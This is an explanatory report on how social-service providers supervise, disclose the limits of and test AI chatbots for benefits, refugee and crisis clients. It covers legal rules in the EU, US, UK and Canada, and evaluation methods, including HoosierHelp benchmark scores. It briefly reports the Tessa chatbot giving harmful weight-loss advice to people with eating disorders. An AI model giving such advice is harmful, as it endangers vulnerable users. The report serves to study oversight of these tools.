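# Human supervision and disclosure of limitations for AI tools that serve social-service clients

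## AI tools in social services and the ways staff supervise them

Benefits agencies, advice charities, refugee organisations and crisis helplines now use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions from clients, the people who seek help from public or nonprofit social services. Some tools reply to clients directly, while others draft replies for staff. Both kinds produce some wrong answers. Finding and correcting them is the job of the frontline provider, the agency or charity that deals with clients in person, by phone or online.

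### How the tools produce an answer

Most of the newer tools use a large language model, a computer program that generates text. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting it until it predicts well which word or part of a word comes next. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. To answer, the model predicts one word or part of a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. It does not look up benefits rules during this process. Its training text may have contained the current rule, last year's rule or a neighbouring state's rule, and the answer reads equally fluently whichever one it reflects.

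Older chatbots follow fixed scripts. The user picks from a menu and receives text that staff wrote in advance. Signpost, an information service for displaced people led by the International Rescue Committee (IRC), compares these chatbots to a phone tree. They give a wrong answer only if staff wrote one or the user chose the wrong option. More often, they fail because the menu doesn't include the client's question.

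Many providers now combine a language model with a library of approved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The provider loads its policy manuals and guidance into a searchable store. When someone asks a question, software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. For example, GOV.UK Chat draws only on guidance published on the British government's website, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI* that the method is attractive for social work because staff can trace each answer back to its source.

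The search may still miss an exception on another page, or the approved document may be out of date. The model may also combine unrelated information. Elrha's *AI-powered knowledge Chatbot (Norwegian Refugee Council)* describes a tool that could merge two documents on different subjects into one slightly inaccurate response. The team kept expert review for that reason, and put source links in every response so that users could check it.

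An agent also takes steps for the user, such as filling in a form or booking an appointment. Nava, a US company that builds digital services for government, has been piloting an assistant that pulls data from several sources to complete benefits applications. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is building a GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers that will guide them through government processes, direct them to services and keep track of earlier conversations. The IRC uses the word "agent" more loosely, for purpose-built chatbots with a defined role, some of which mainly answer questions. The difference between answering and acting matters for supervision because a client can read a wrong answer before acting on it, while a wrong figure that an agent enters on a form may reach the benefits office before anyone has looked at it.

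### Client-facing and staff-assist tools

A client-facing tool is an AI system that gives its answers directly to the client. A staff-assist tool drafts or suggests answers for staff, who then deal with the client. The same software can be used in either way.

The most prominent client-facing tool for benefits advice is America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that it draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each one. Users can ask about eligibility, forms, fees and deadlines, or upload a letter from a federal agency and ask about it, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). It cannot yet submit applications, but will in 2027, according to the site.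 Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes a tool that caseworkers can ask how a change in a client's income might affect benefits. It replies in plain language with cited sources and suggested next steps, and the caseworker decides eligibility.

Refugee organisations also use AI both to help clients directly and to support staff. The International Rescue Committee has a virtual assistant called ALMA, still at an early stage, that helps refugees and other newcomers to the United States with documents, job preparation and access to services. Signpost employs human moderators who answer messages from displaced people, and the International Rescue Committee (2026) is adding AI to help them reply.

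The risk of client-facing tools is clearest in crisis support. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States deployed a chatbot called Tessa for people with eating disorders, then took it offline after advocates reported that it was giving harmful weight-loss advice (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025, *AI is being used in social services*). A WhatsApp crisis hotline in India instead uses AI to assist its staff. Counsellors can request a draft at any point in a conversation, then send, edit or discard it. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) report in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* that the deployment involved more than 200 counsellors and 200,000 conversations.

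### Why providers use the tools

AI tools could help people who currently get no answer from social services, or get one too late. In *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI*, Sanders (2023) wrote of a gap of more than $80 billion in access to US benefits and of agencies that were "severely understaffed". At the time, he ran Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit working to close that gap. Code for America's research, described in *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, found that people often deal with government on the bus, at the playground or between jobs, when they cannot wait on hold. A chatbot can give them a payment date or a list of required forms at any hour, which leaves staff more time for appeals and other complex cases.

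Demand has grown in the other fields as well. The IRC began testing AI as displacement rose steeply (Beaty, 2024, *AI could help scale humanitarian responses*). By mid-2026, nearly 118 million people were living in forced displacement. On the Indian hotline, counsellors handle several distressed people at once. Of the 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 78.6% agreed that the drafts reduced their stress, and 67.9% agreed that the tool helps to keep clients safe. These are self-reports, and the study did not measure how clients fared.

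Human advisers also make mistakes. Canadian auditors, for example, have found frequent errors in what tax advisers tell callers. In a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the most difficult client scenarios, according to the Digital Government Hub. A gain that large implies that caseworkers made a fair number of mistakes without the chatbot. The benefit depends on the quality of the tool. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to US food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers with factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

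A fair test of an AI tool compares it with what the client would otherwise get, which may be a hurried adviser or a closed phone line. A tool's mistake can reach more people than one adviser's would, because the tool can repeat it to everyone who asks the same question until somebody notices. In the IRC's early pilots, staff productivity rose by nearly 70%, but the systems met quality standards only about 75% of the time, and staff had to review responses before sharing them.

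### What a wrong answer costs a client

A social-service client misled by an AI tool may lose income or miss a deadline that does not recur, which is harder to put right than a mistaken online purchase. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance programme in the United States, pays monthly benefits to low-income households. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that a wrong SNAP determination can deprive an applicant of basic subsistence. Wrong advice can do similar damage before a determination is made. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), which presents a tool to assist peer support workers in behavioural health, gives the example of incorrect information about eligibility for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

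Clients also have difficulty checking what they read, since most ask because they do not know the rules. Some have no other source of help. The IRC describes Maryam, who left Afghanistan for Italy with her family in 2021. She asked about refugee policy and the documents she needed, but got no helpful information until she found Signpost's Italian service. Sleep and colleagues add that AI can cause or prolong trauma among people who use social services, many of whom have painful histories.

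The invented case of Denise shows how an ordinary error causes harm. Denise works in a care home in the United States and receives $430 a month in SNAP benefits for herself and two children. On 20 March she learns by letter that the county will stop her benefits on 1 April because it counted overtime she no longer works. The phone line is closed at nine that evening, so she asks the county's chatbot how long she has to appeal. The chatbot replies that she can request a hearing within 90 days and links to the county's page on hearings.

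The reply is true, but it leaves out a rule Denise needs. A household on SNAP generally keeps its benefits during an appeal only if it requests the hearing within the notice period, which in her case ends on 31 March. That rule is on a different page of the county's website, which the search did not retrieve. It is also on the third page of the letter, in the kind of language that led her to use the chatbot. Following the link would not have helped, because the page on hearings mentions only the 90 days. Seeing no reason to hurry, Denise waits for her employer to send corrected payslips and files her appeal on 14 April. She wins in mid-June, and the county gives her the three payments she missed, $1,290 in all. By then she has borrowed money for groceries and fallen behind on her rent.

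Denise's case is an example of an error mode, a recurring way in which a tool goes wrong, described together with its trigger. Here the trigger is a question about appeal deadlines from someone whose benefits are about to stop, and the error is leaving out the shorter deadline. An error mode can also involve how a tool speaks to users. Signpost's protection officers noticed that chatbots were giving users orders in an authoritative tone, and the team began to track it. A provider keeps a running list of error modes, called an error register, which records how often each one occurs, what harm it is likely to cause, what safeguard is in place and whom the provider has told about it.

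### Three points at which staff can supervise

Under **review before release**, staff must approve an answer before the client receives it. Citizens Advice, a British charity, has used a version of this with its staff-assist tool Caddy, where supervisors check the drafts. A caseworker who knew the SNAP rule could have added one sentence to Denise's answer, and Denise would have appealed in time. But review takes staff time for every answer, including the many that need no change, and Denise would have received her reply the next morning at the earliest.

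Review also works only if the reviewer notices the error. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's answer when it is wrong, and a busy caseworker could easily approve a fluent, accurate sentence about 90 days. Under-reliance means rejecting an answer when it is right, which wastes the tool and may leave the client with something worse. The catch rate is the share of a tool's wrong answers that reviewers stop or correct. If reviewers fix 35 of 50 wrong drafts, the catch rate is 70%. Counting edits does not measure this rate. Pham and colleagues analysed 27,778 drafts that the Indian counsellors had substantially rewritten, and the most common change, made in 55% of them, was removing a question. Counsellors often did that to build rapport or to suit their own style, so the figure is weak evidence of how many mistakes they caught.

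**During the conversation.** In a handover, the tool transfers a conversation to a member of staff. The client may ask for this, or the provider may set triggers, such as a mention of suicide or a question for which the search finds no good source. Kapila (2026), in an opinion column, describes Razia, a Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh whose name had wrongly disappeared from a food register. Her chatbot passed the case to a human decision-maker, and she was back on the register within the day. In the same column, an elderly man, Azmat, loses his aid because he cannot update his biometric record, and finds no person to appeal to. These brief anecdotes illustrate that handover needs both a trigger and someone available to take the case. Denise's conversation had neither, since she was satisfied with the answer, the search had found a relevant page, and the county had nobody on duty at nine in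 the evening. A rule that sent every question about appeals to staff would have helped her, provided that someone called back before 31 March.

In after-the-fact review, staff check a sample of answers that clients have already received. This takes far less staff time than reading every answer and does not make clients wait. It rarely helps the person who received a wrong answer, because staff would have to pick that conversation and contact the client in time. Its main use is to show what kinds of errors the tool makes, so that the provider can protect later clients.

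How fast it does so depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the county's chatbot gives Denise's answer to 20 clients a month, and staff check a random 2% of conversations. The chance that a month's sample includes at least one of those 20 conversations is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. Over six months the chance rises to about 91%, but by then 120 clients have received the answer, and the reviewer still has to recognise what is missing from it. Tools also change between samples. Stan reported that some of America.gov's answers were different within hours of its launch, so a sample with no errors one week may not describe the tool that clients use the next.

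Once staff find a type of error, the provider can warn people about it while engineers work on a fix. Disclosure means telling people they are dealing with AI, what it can and cannot do, and where it is known to err. Denise would have had the deadline she needed if the provider had put a line under every answer about appeals, telling clients whose benefits are about to stop to request a hearing before the date in their letter. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would have given her no reason to doubt the 90 days.

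## What laws and official rules require

In most places, no law would have required Denise's county to warn clients about its chatbot's weakness on appeals. Lawmakers have focused mainly on whether people know they are dealing with AI and how far an agency may rely on AI when it decides a claim. The rules differ for public agencies, charities and the companies that supply the tools.

### The EU duty to tell people they are dealing with AI

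The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required the "provider" of a system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A charity or benefits agency that only uses someone else's system is a "deployer" under the Act.

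The duty falls on the supplier because the notice is part of the system's design. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the supplier must make sure that everyone who uses the system receives the notice, whichever organisation deploys it. A charity that licenses a finished chatbot should therefore get one that already shows the notice. A benefits agency that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name is both supplier and deployer, so it must provide the notice itself. The same is true of an organisation that modifies an existing system, such as by training it on new data, and relaunches it under its own name. It is less clear who must provide the notice when a charity adds its own document library to a bought chatbot, so the charity would benefit from agreeing this in the contract.

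The supplier can choose the form of the notice, but people must receive it no later than their first interaction. It is not enough to include a clause in the terms and conditions, call the tool an "assistant", or state in a general banner that services on the website use AI.

Article 50(1) makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. Suppliers cannot rely on it for a tool open to the general public if that public includes vulnerable people to whom the use of AI is less obvious. Almost no chatbot on a benefits or refugee-advice website would therefore qualify.

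The notice must also suit people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, even if the tool is not aimed at them, since a chatbot open to anyone will reach them too. The guidelines recommend simpler wording for people with low digital literacy. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission considers reminders during the conversation likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including legal assistance, complaints handling and conversations with people in distress. Most of the services described so far involve at least one of these settings. The tool must also disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks.

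Staff-assist tools mostly fall outside Article 50(1) because the client deals with a person. But a service is not exempt just because staff could step in. Where a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI replies need a notice unless staff, as the client's main contact, have properly reviewed and sent them. An EU charity with a tool like Caddy could therefore send clients AI-drafted text without mentioning AI. Chatbots that only follow fixed rules are also outside the article because they are not AI systems under the Act.

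A separate rule covers AI-written text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, including public administration. A benefits agency that used AI to write its web guidance would have to label it, unless someone had reviewed the text and the agency took editorial responsibility for it. *Show your work* (2026), an account of the guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the reviewer needs the competence to judge the content, enough time and information, and real authority to change or reject it. The EU describes human review less exactly for chatbot replies.

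The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public bodies.

### When the EU treats a benefits tool as high-risk

The high-risk uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act include its use by public authorities, or on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, give examples. A system that analyses an unemployment claim and recommends a decision to a case handler is high-risk. So is a system that flags sickness-benefit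 claims for possible fraud, even though a case handler then investigates, because the flag can delay or suspend a payment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement does not affect the classification, because it does not change the system's purpose.

The European Commission treats a chatbot for case handlers as high-risk if it answers legal questions about a particular claim, because its answers materially influence the decision. A chatbot that only retrieves facts, such as the claimant's age, is exempt as long as the case handler must review them. By this reasoning, the tool Route Fifty describes, which answers caseworkers' questions about a client's benefits, would probably be high-risk if an EU authority used it.

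An independent advice charity usually falls outside this category because it is not a public authority and does not act for one, though a charity that assesses claims under contract to a benefits agency would be covered. Annex III has a separate entry for tools that help authorities examine asylum applications.

Three articles set out most of what high-risk status means for human supervision:

- Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output, override or ignore it, and stop it.
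- Article 26 requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend its use if it poses a serious risk, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.
- Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system. The assessment covers who may suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system, and how people can complain.

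These articles do not specify how the work should be organised, how many cases one person may review in a day, or what share of errors reviewers must catch.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Benefits tools come under the earlier date. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems for public authorities that are already on the market by the earlier date have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. The duties are otherwise largely unchanged, according to McCann FitzGerald's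 *Essential Services Spotlight*.

EU data protection law already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A benefits office whose staff almost always accept a tool's recommendation could face the same argument.

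### US federal agencies

The main rules for federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, someone's access to critical government services. It can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

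The memorandum does not define "principal basis", so each agency has to judge how much weight an output carries. A recommendation that caseworkers nearly always follow looks like a principal basis, while a summary they read alongside the full file may not be. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including those that affect whether people can apply for critical federal benefits, how their applications are decided and whether they remain eligible. An agency that disagrees in a particular case must put its reasons in writing.

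Under this test, general answers from America.gov would probably not count as high-impact, because the user, not an agency, acts on them. That could change in 2027, when the site is due to begin submitting applications.

High-impact AI must meet seven minimum practices. The agency has to:

- test the tool before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone uninvolved in development reviews and the official who accepts the risk signs;
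- monitor the tool in use, with periodic human review, for poor performance and harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm;
- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- invite feedback from users and the public, and use it.

None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell clients that they are dealing with AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out when possible. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Vought gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to comply or stop using the tool.

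Compliance was uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on an inquiry to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

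The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, so it no longer had to apply the seven practices to them. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may be fair readings of the "principal basis" test, but they also show how much depends on an agency's own judgement. Five departments, including Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, had neither replied nor published an updated inventory. FedScoop relied on agencies' own statements and inventories, so its findings show who completed the paperwork but give little evidence of how well the safeguards work.

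The memorandum applies only to federal executive agencies and to AI that others develop or use on their behalf. It does not itself bind charities or the states that run SNAP, but a charity that answers a helpline for a federal agency may have similar terms in its contract. The memorandum gives clients no enforceable rights.

### Food assistance and state laws

States run SNAP under federal regulations that allow only state agency employees hired under merit-system standards (through open competition instead of patronage) to conduct certification interviews and certify households. Volunteers and other outsiders may help with outreach, prescreening and applications. These regulations predate chatbots, but the same division of work suits them well. A chatbot can explain the rules or help with a form, while a state employee has to decide the claim. If the state denies the claim, the household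 must receive written notice of the reason and of its right to a hearing.

Several state laws on chatbots apply only to government or only to business. Since 1 January 2026, Texas has required state and local government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, even if this would be obvious. When California state agencies use generative AI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits, they must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human employee. Utah generally requires a business to disclose its use of AI in a consumer transaction only if the customer clearly asks, and this rule may not cover free advice from a charity.

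Illinois goes further for mental health services. A 2025 law bars AI from conducting therapy with clients and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan. Few statutes require review before release. The law exempts peer support, so its effect on a helpline depends on what the helpline offers.

Some states also regulate the AI that agencies use in decisions. Connecticut, for example, requires state agencies to assess AI systems for unlawful discrimination and to publish a yearly inventory that records whether each system makes or supports decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution requires a state to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. That duty still applies when the state uses software to make the decision.

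### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations, including charities, may now generally make significant decisions about people without human involvement, though stricter limits apply if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and have a person intervene. These safeguards apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A caseworker who approves every recommendation without considering it would not meet that standard. Social security law has long allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

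The UK has no general equivalent of Article 50(1), but central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. Each record follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and describes what the tool does, what its risks are, how staff oversee it and how people can appeal. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and it does not bind councils or charities. Departments were slow to comply. In January 2025, almost a year after the records became mandatory, the government had published only 33.

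Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, but not provinces or charities. It covers systems that make, or help an official make, an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. The department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, while the system may decide alone at the two lower ones. At every level, the department must give notice that it uses automation and explain an unfavourable decision to the client.

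### How the rules apply to two tools

The table compares a chatbot that explains benefit rules to the public with a tool that reads a claim and recommends to a caseworker that the agency refuse it.

| Rules | Chatbot that explains benefit rules | Tool that recommends refusing a claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU, now | AI notice from the supplier, probably with reminders | No Article 50(1) notice to the claimant; limits on solely automated decisions |
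| EU, from December 2027 | No high-risk duties if it only explains rules | Human oversight, logs, rights assessment, notice to the claimant |
| US federal agencies | Seven minimum practices only if its answers are a principal basis for a decision or action | Seven minimum practices, unless the agency documents that the recommendation is not a principal basis |
| US states, for SNAP | May help people understand the rules and apply | State employee decides; written reasons and a right to a hearing |
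| UK central government | Public transparency record | Public transparency record; safeguards if staff have no meaningful involvement |
| Canadian federal departments | Outside the directive if it gives only general information | Impact assessment, notice and explanation; a person decides at the two higher levels |

It is less clear whether a chatbot is high-risk once it assesses individual cases. Suppose Denise lived in an EU country, gave a public authority's chatbot her new wages and asked whether she still qualified. The European Commission's draft gives no example of a benefits chatbot for the public, and the Commission classifies the closest examples differently. It does not count a tool as high-risk if it matches people with suitable support services and fills in their applications, or if it shows loan applicants how their answers may affect approval. But it does count a system that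 invites people to health screening and checks whether they are eligible. An authority can avoid the high-risk category by limiting its chatbot to general rules, though the chatbot would then be less useful to someone like Denise.

Article 50(1) gives the claimant no right to know about the refusal tool, because she never uses it. An EU agency may therefore have no duty under the Act to tell her that AI influenced the refusal until December 2027, or until 2030 if the tool is already in place.

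### How accurate is accurate enough

None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for a chatbot that explains benefits. The chatbot that misled Denise could have satisfied Article 50(1) and the Texas law by stating in one line that it was AI.

For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the supplier must declare in the instructions. Technical standards should eventually define "appropriate" more precisely, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Vought likewise requires US agencies to plan for withdrawing high-impact AI that does not perform at an "appropriate level", without giving a figure. However, his memorandum does require the impact assessment to compare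 the tool's expected benefits with the agency's existing process.

SNAP has a numerical standard for payment errors. Under a 2025 federal law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits from October 2027. The rate counts only overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits, so it excludes families who never apply because a chatbot told them they earned too much.

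The provider therefore has to choose its own standard, and a single accuracy percentage will not be enough because some mistakes do more harm than others. If a chatbot answers 5,000 questions a month and 96% of the answers are right, 200 are wrong. Those mistakes would be a nuisance if they were about office opening hours, but could cause many families to lose their income if they were about appeal deadlines.

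Courts have sometimes made an organisation pay for wrong advice. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Clients of a US federal agency have less protection. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff told him a limit that Congress had since changed, and he lost six months of payments by relying on their answer. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money the law did not allow.

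## Finding a tool's errors before clients use it

Because no rule sets a minimum accuracy for benefits chatbots, a provider has to find out for itself where its tool goes wrong. Providers usually do this by asking the tool questions that staff can already answer. A supplier's own test scores are a poor substitute because, as *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) points out, they often come from automated tests that barely resemble the real work.

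### Choosing the questions

The best questions to start testing with are ones clients have already asked. A provider can take them from helpline notes, emails and website searches, removing personal details but keeping the clients' wording. "They cut off my stamps, what now" is a harder test than a clearly worded question about appealing a SNAP termination. But a few hundred real questions may include very few of the unusual cases in which a mistake harms a client most.

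Case audits help fill that gap. Gosciak and colleagues used federal quality-control data on SNAP to build a 770-question test. They focused on common mistakes that agencies made between 2017 and 2022, such as ignoring income that a client had reported. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and former SNAP auditors revised them. Appeal decisions are another source. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* used California's public database of these decisions, where each record gives the agency's reason, the client's objection and the outcome.

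A test should include some questions twice, with one fact about the client changed. In the SNAP test, a client asks whether she can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. She can if she is over 60 or receives disability benefits, but a younger client without a disability cannot. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) covered 50 government benefits in a similar way, with one eligible and one ineligible person for each. A chatbot that tells everyone they qualify would get half of those questions right.

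### Agreeing on the answers

Two experts should confirm each answer separately, as experts did for the SNAP test. If they disagree, the question may be unclear or the agency's guidance may contradict itself, and the provider needs to know about either problem before launch.

Each answer in the answer key also needs a source and a date. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a 30-question pilot in which every answer came line by line from federal regulations or agency guidance. Dates matter because correct answers change. *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 2 testing and automation* comes from Propel, whose app over five million people use each month to check their SNAP balance and manage their benefits. One of its test questions asks for the maximum benefit for a single person, and the tool passes if its answer includes $292. SNAP amounts change every October,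 so a tool that gives the correct new figure would eventually fail this test if the answer key weren't updated.

An official answer key can have gaps. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) checked AI legal research tools against a US Department of Labor report on state laws. One tool listed provisions missing from the report, and the researchers confirmed they were real. When a tool and the key disagree, someone should look up the rule again before counting the tool's answer as wrong.

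For an open question, the experts list the points a good answer must contain. For Denise's question, these are the 90-day limit, the earlier deadline for keeping her benefits and how to request a hearing. The experts should also mark any point an answer must never omit, such as the earlier deadline. The software developer Simon Willison describes one of Propel's published test cases, in which a client who has received a denial letter asks for all her options. The answer should mention an appeal or fair hearing.

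### Running the test

A language model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so the provider should ask each question several times. Repeating questions also shows which errors are occasional and which happen every time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged seven of 68 cases in one set. When the researchers ran each of those seven cases ten times, the model got all 70 attempts wrong.

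When the authors repeated the test a month later, the model answered most of those cases correctly, although its name and version had not changed. The authors' company, Aethis, offers a competing product, which gives them a reason to stress this instability. Still, a provider should record the date of every test and repeat it regularly, even if the supplier has announced no change, because doing so takes little effort.

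The wording of a question can affect the answer as much as its content. Social Security Scotland, which pays devolved benefits, tried out a chatbot to help its phone advisers. *Agent assist AI bot*, by the agency's content designers, describes two similar questions about Scottish Child Payment. Both answers should have covered kinship care, in which relatives or friends look after a child, but only one did. A provider can catch such errors by testing each question in three or four wordings, including one with spelling mistakes and one with irrelevant details.

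Testing should also cover languages that the tool isn't advertised as supporting. In *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, Guarino describes a chat that switched into Haitian Creole, and the model continued in Creole. A model can reply in a language even if no one has checked its answers in it.

Tests should include whole conversations, because clients rarely give all the relevant facts in their first message. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) compared 12 models on SNAP questions, with and without the chance to ask the client follow-up questions. It graded each answer on about six or seven criteria that SNAP experts had validated. On average, the models met 28.2% of the criteria when they had to reply at once and 52.7% when they could ask for more information. Adding web search raised the latter figure to 58.4%. A provider that tests only single questions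 may therefore misjudge a tool that can hold a conversation.

### Scoring wrong, incomplete and refused answers

Wrong answers, incomplete answers and refusals need separate scores because they affect clients differently. A wrong answer may send someone to the wrong office. An incomplete one may leave out a deadline. A refusal may at least prompt the client to phone.

A sample conversation from Vals AI shows the problem with a single score. A client in Missouri asks how long her remaining benefits will stay on her card after her case closes. Missouri removes each deposit 274 days after issuing it, even if she keeps using the card. The model found the federal rules but could not confirm which of two options Missouri had chosen, so it told her to assume the stricter one. The answer met only three of the five criteria, or 60%, but a client who followed it would have spent the money before Missouri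 removed it.

Providers can use a second AI model to score thousands of answers, but they need to check its scores. Vals AI compared its AI grader with SNAP experts on 124 criteria, and the two agreed on 80.6%. The grader passed seven of the roughly 40 criteria that the experts had failed. Because a grader can miss faults at this rate, about one in six, staff should read the answers on appeals, terminations and safety themselves.

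Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, but they can make a tool look more accurate than it is. Nava's chatbot scored 85% on multiple-choice questions and 76% on open versions of the same questions.

### HoosierHelp: finding local services in Indiana

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the work of a 211 helpline, the free US service that refers people to local help with food, housing, bills and healthcare. The test used 3,971 services from Indiana's public 211 directory, with details such as location, opening hours, eligibility rules and required documents. An AI model played the client from a hidden profile and gave most details only when asked. The agent had up to eight turns to question the client, search the directory and recommend services.

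The researchers ran 240 conversations with each of seven models. Half the clients needed one service and half needed two. In half the conversations, no service matched the client's first request, but the client would accept another place, time or way of applying if the agent asked. Some clients cooperated, while others were impatient, rambled, contradicted themselves or asked for something impossible, such as having the agent pay a bill.

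Each model received one score for the share of conversations in which it recommended exactly the right services and another for the share in which it searched the directory with exactly the right details. The last four columns of the table break down the first score.

| Model | Right services (%) | Right search details (%) | First request possible (%) | First request impossible (%) | Cooperative client (%) | Self-contradictory client (%) |
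|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 67.5 | 36.7 | 82.5 | 52.5 | 85.4 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 38.8 | 72.5 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.7 | 23.8 | 85.0 | 38.3 | 64.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.5 | 30.0 | 69.2 | 45.8 | 81.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.1 | 36.7 | 78.3 | 35.8 | 72.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.1 | 25.0 | 69.2 | 45.0 | 83.3 | 10.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.4 | 34.6 | 60.8 | 30.0 | 56.3 | 22.9 |

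The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, chose the right services in 67.5% of conversations but used the right search details in only 36.7%. An agent that drops a detail can still reach the right service by luck. For example, if its search leaves out that a client has no photo ID, it may still pick a food pantry that doesn't require one. The same mistake may send the next client without ID to a pantry that turns her away.

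Every model did worse when the client's first request could not be met. One client wanted tax help on a Friday between 12:30 and 2:30, and nothing nearby matched. The client would have accepted an office in another town, Rising Sun, but the agent never asked. It dropped the time requirement, then searched a county the client had not mentioned and recommended the wrong office. In another conversation, a cooperative client asked for help with public safety and food. The agent found a police department but never searched for food.

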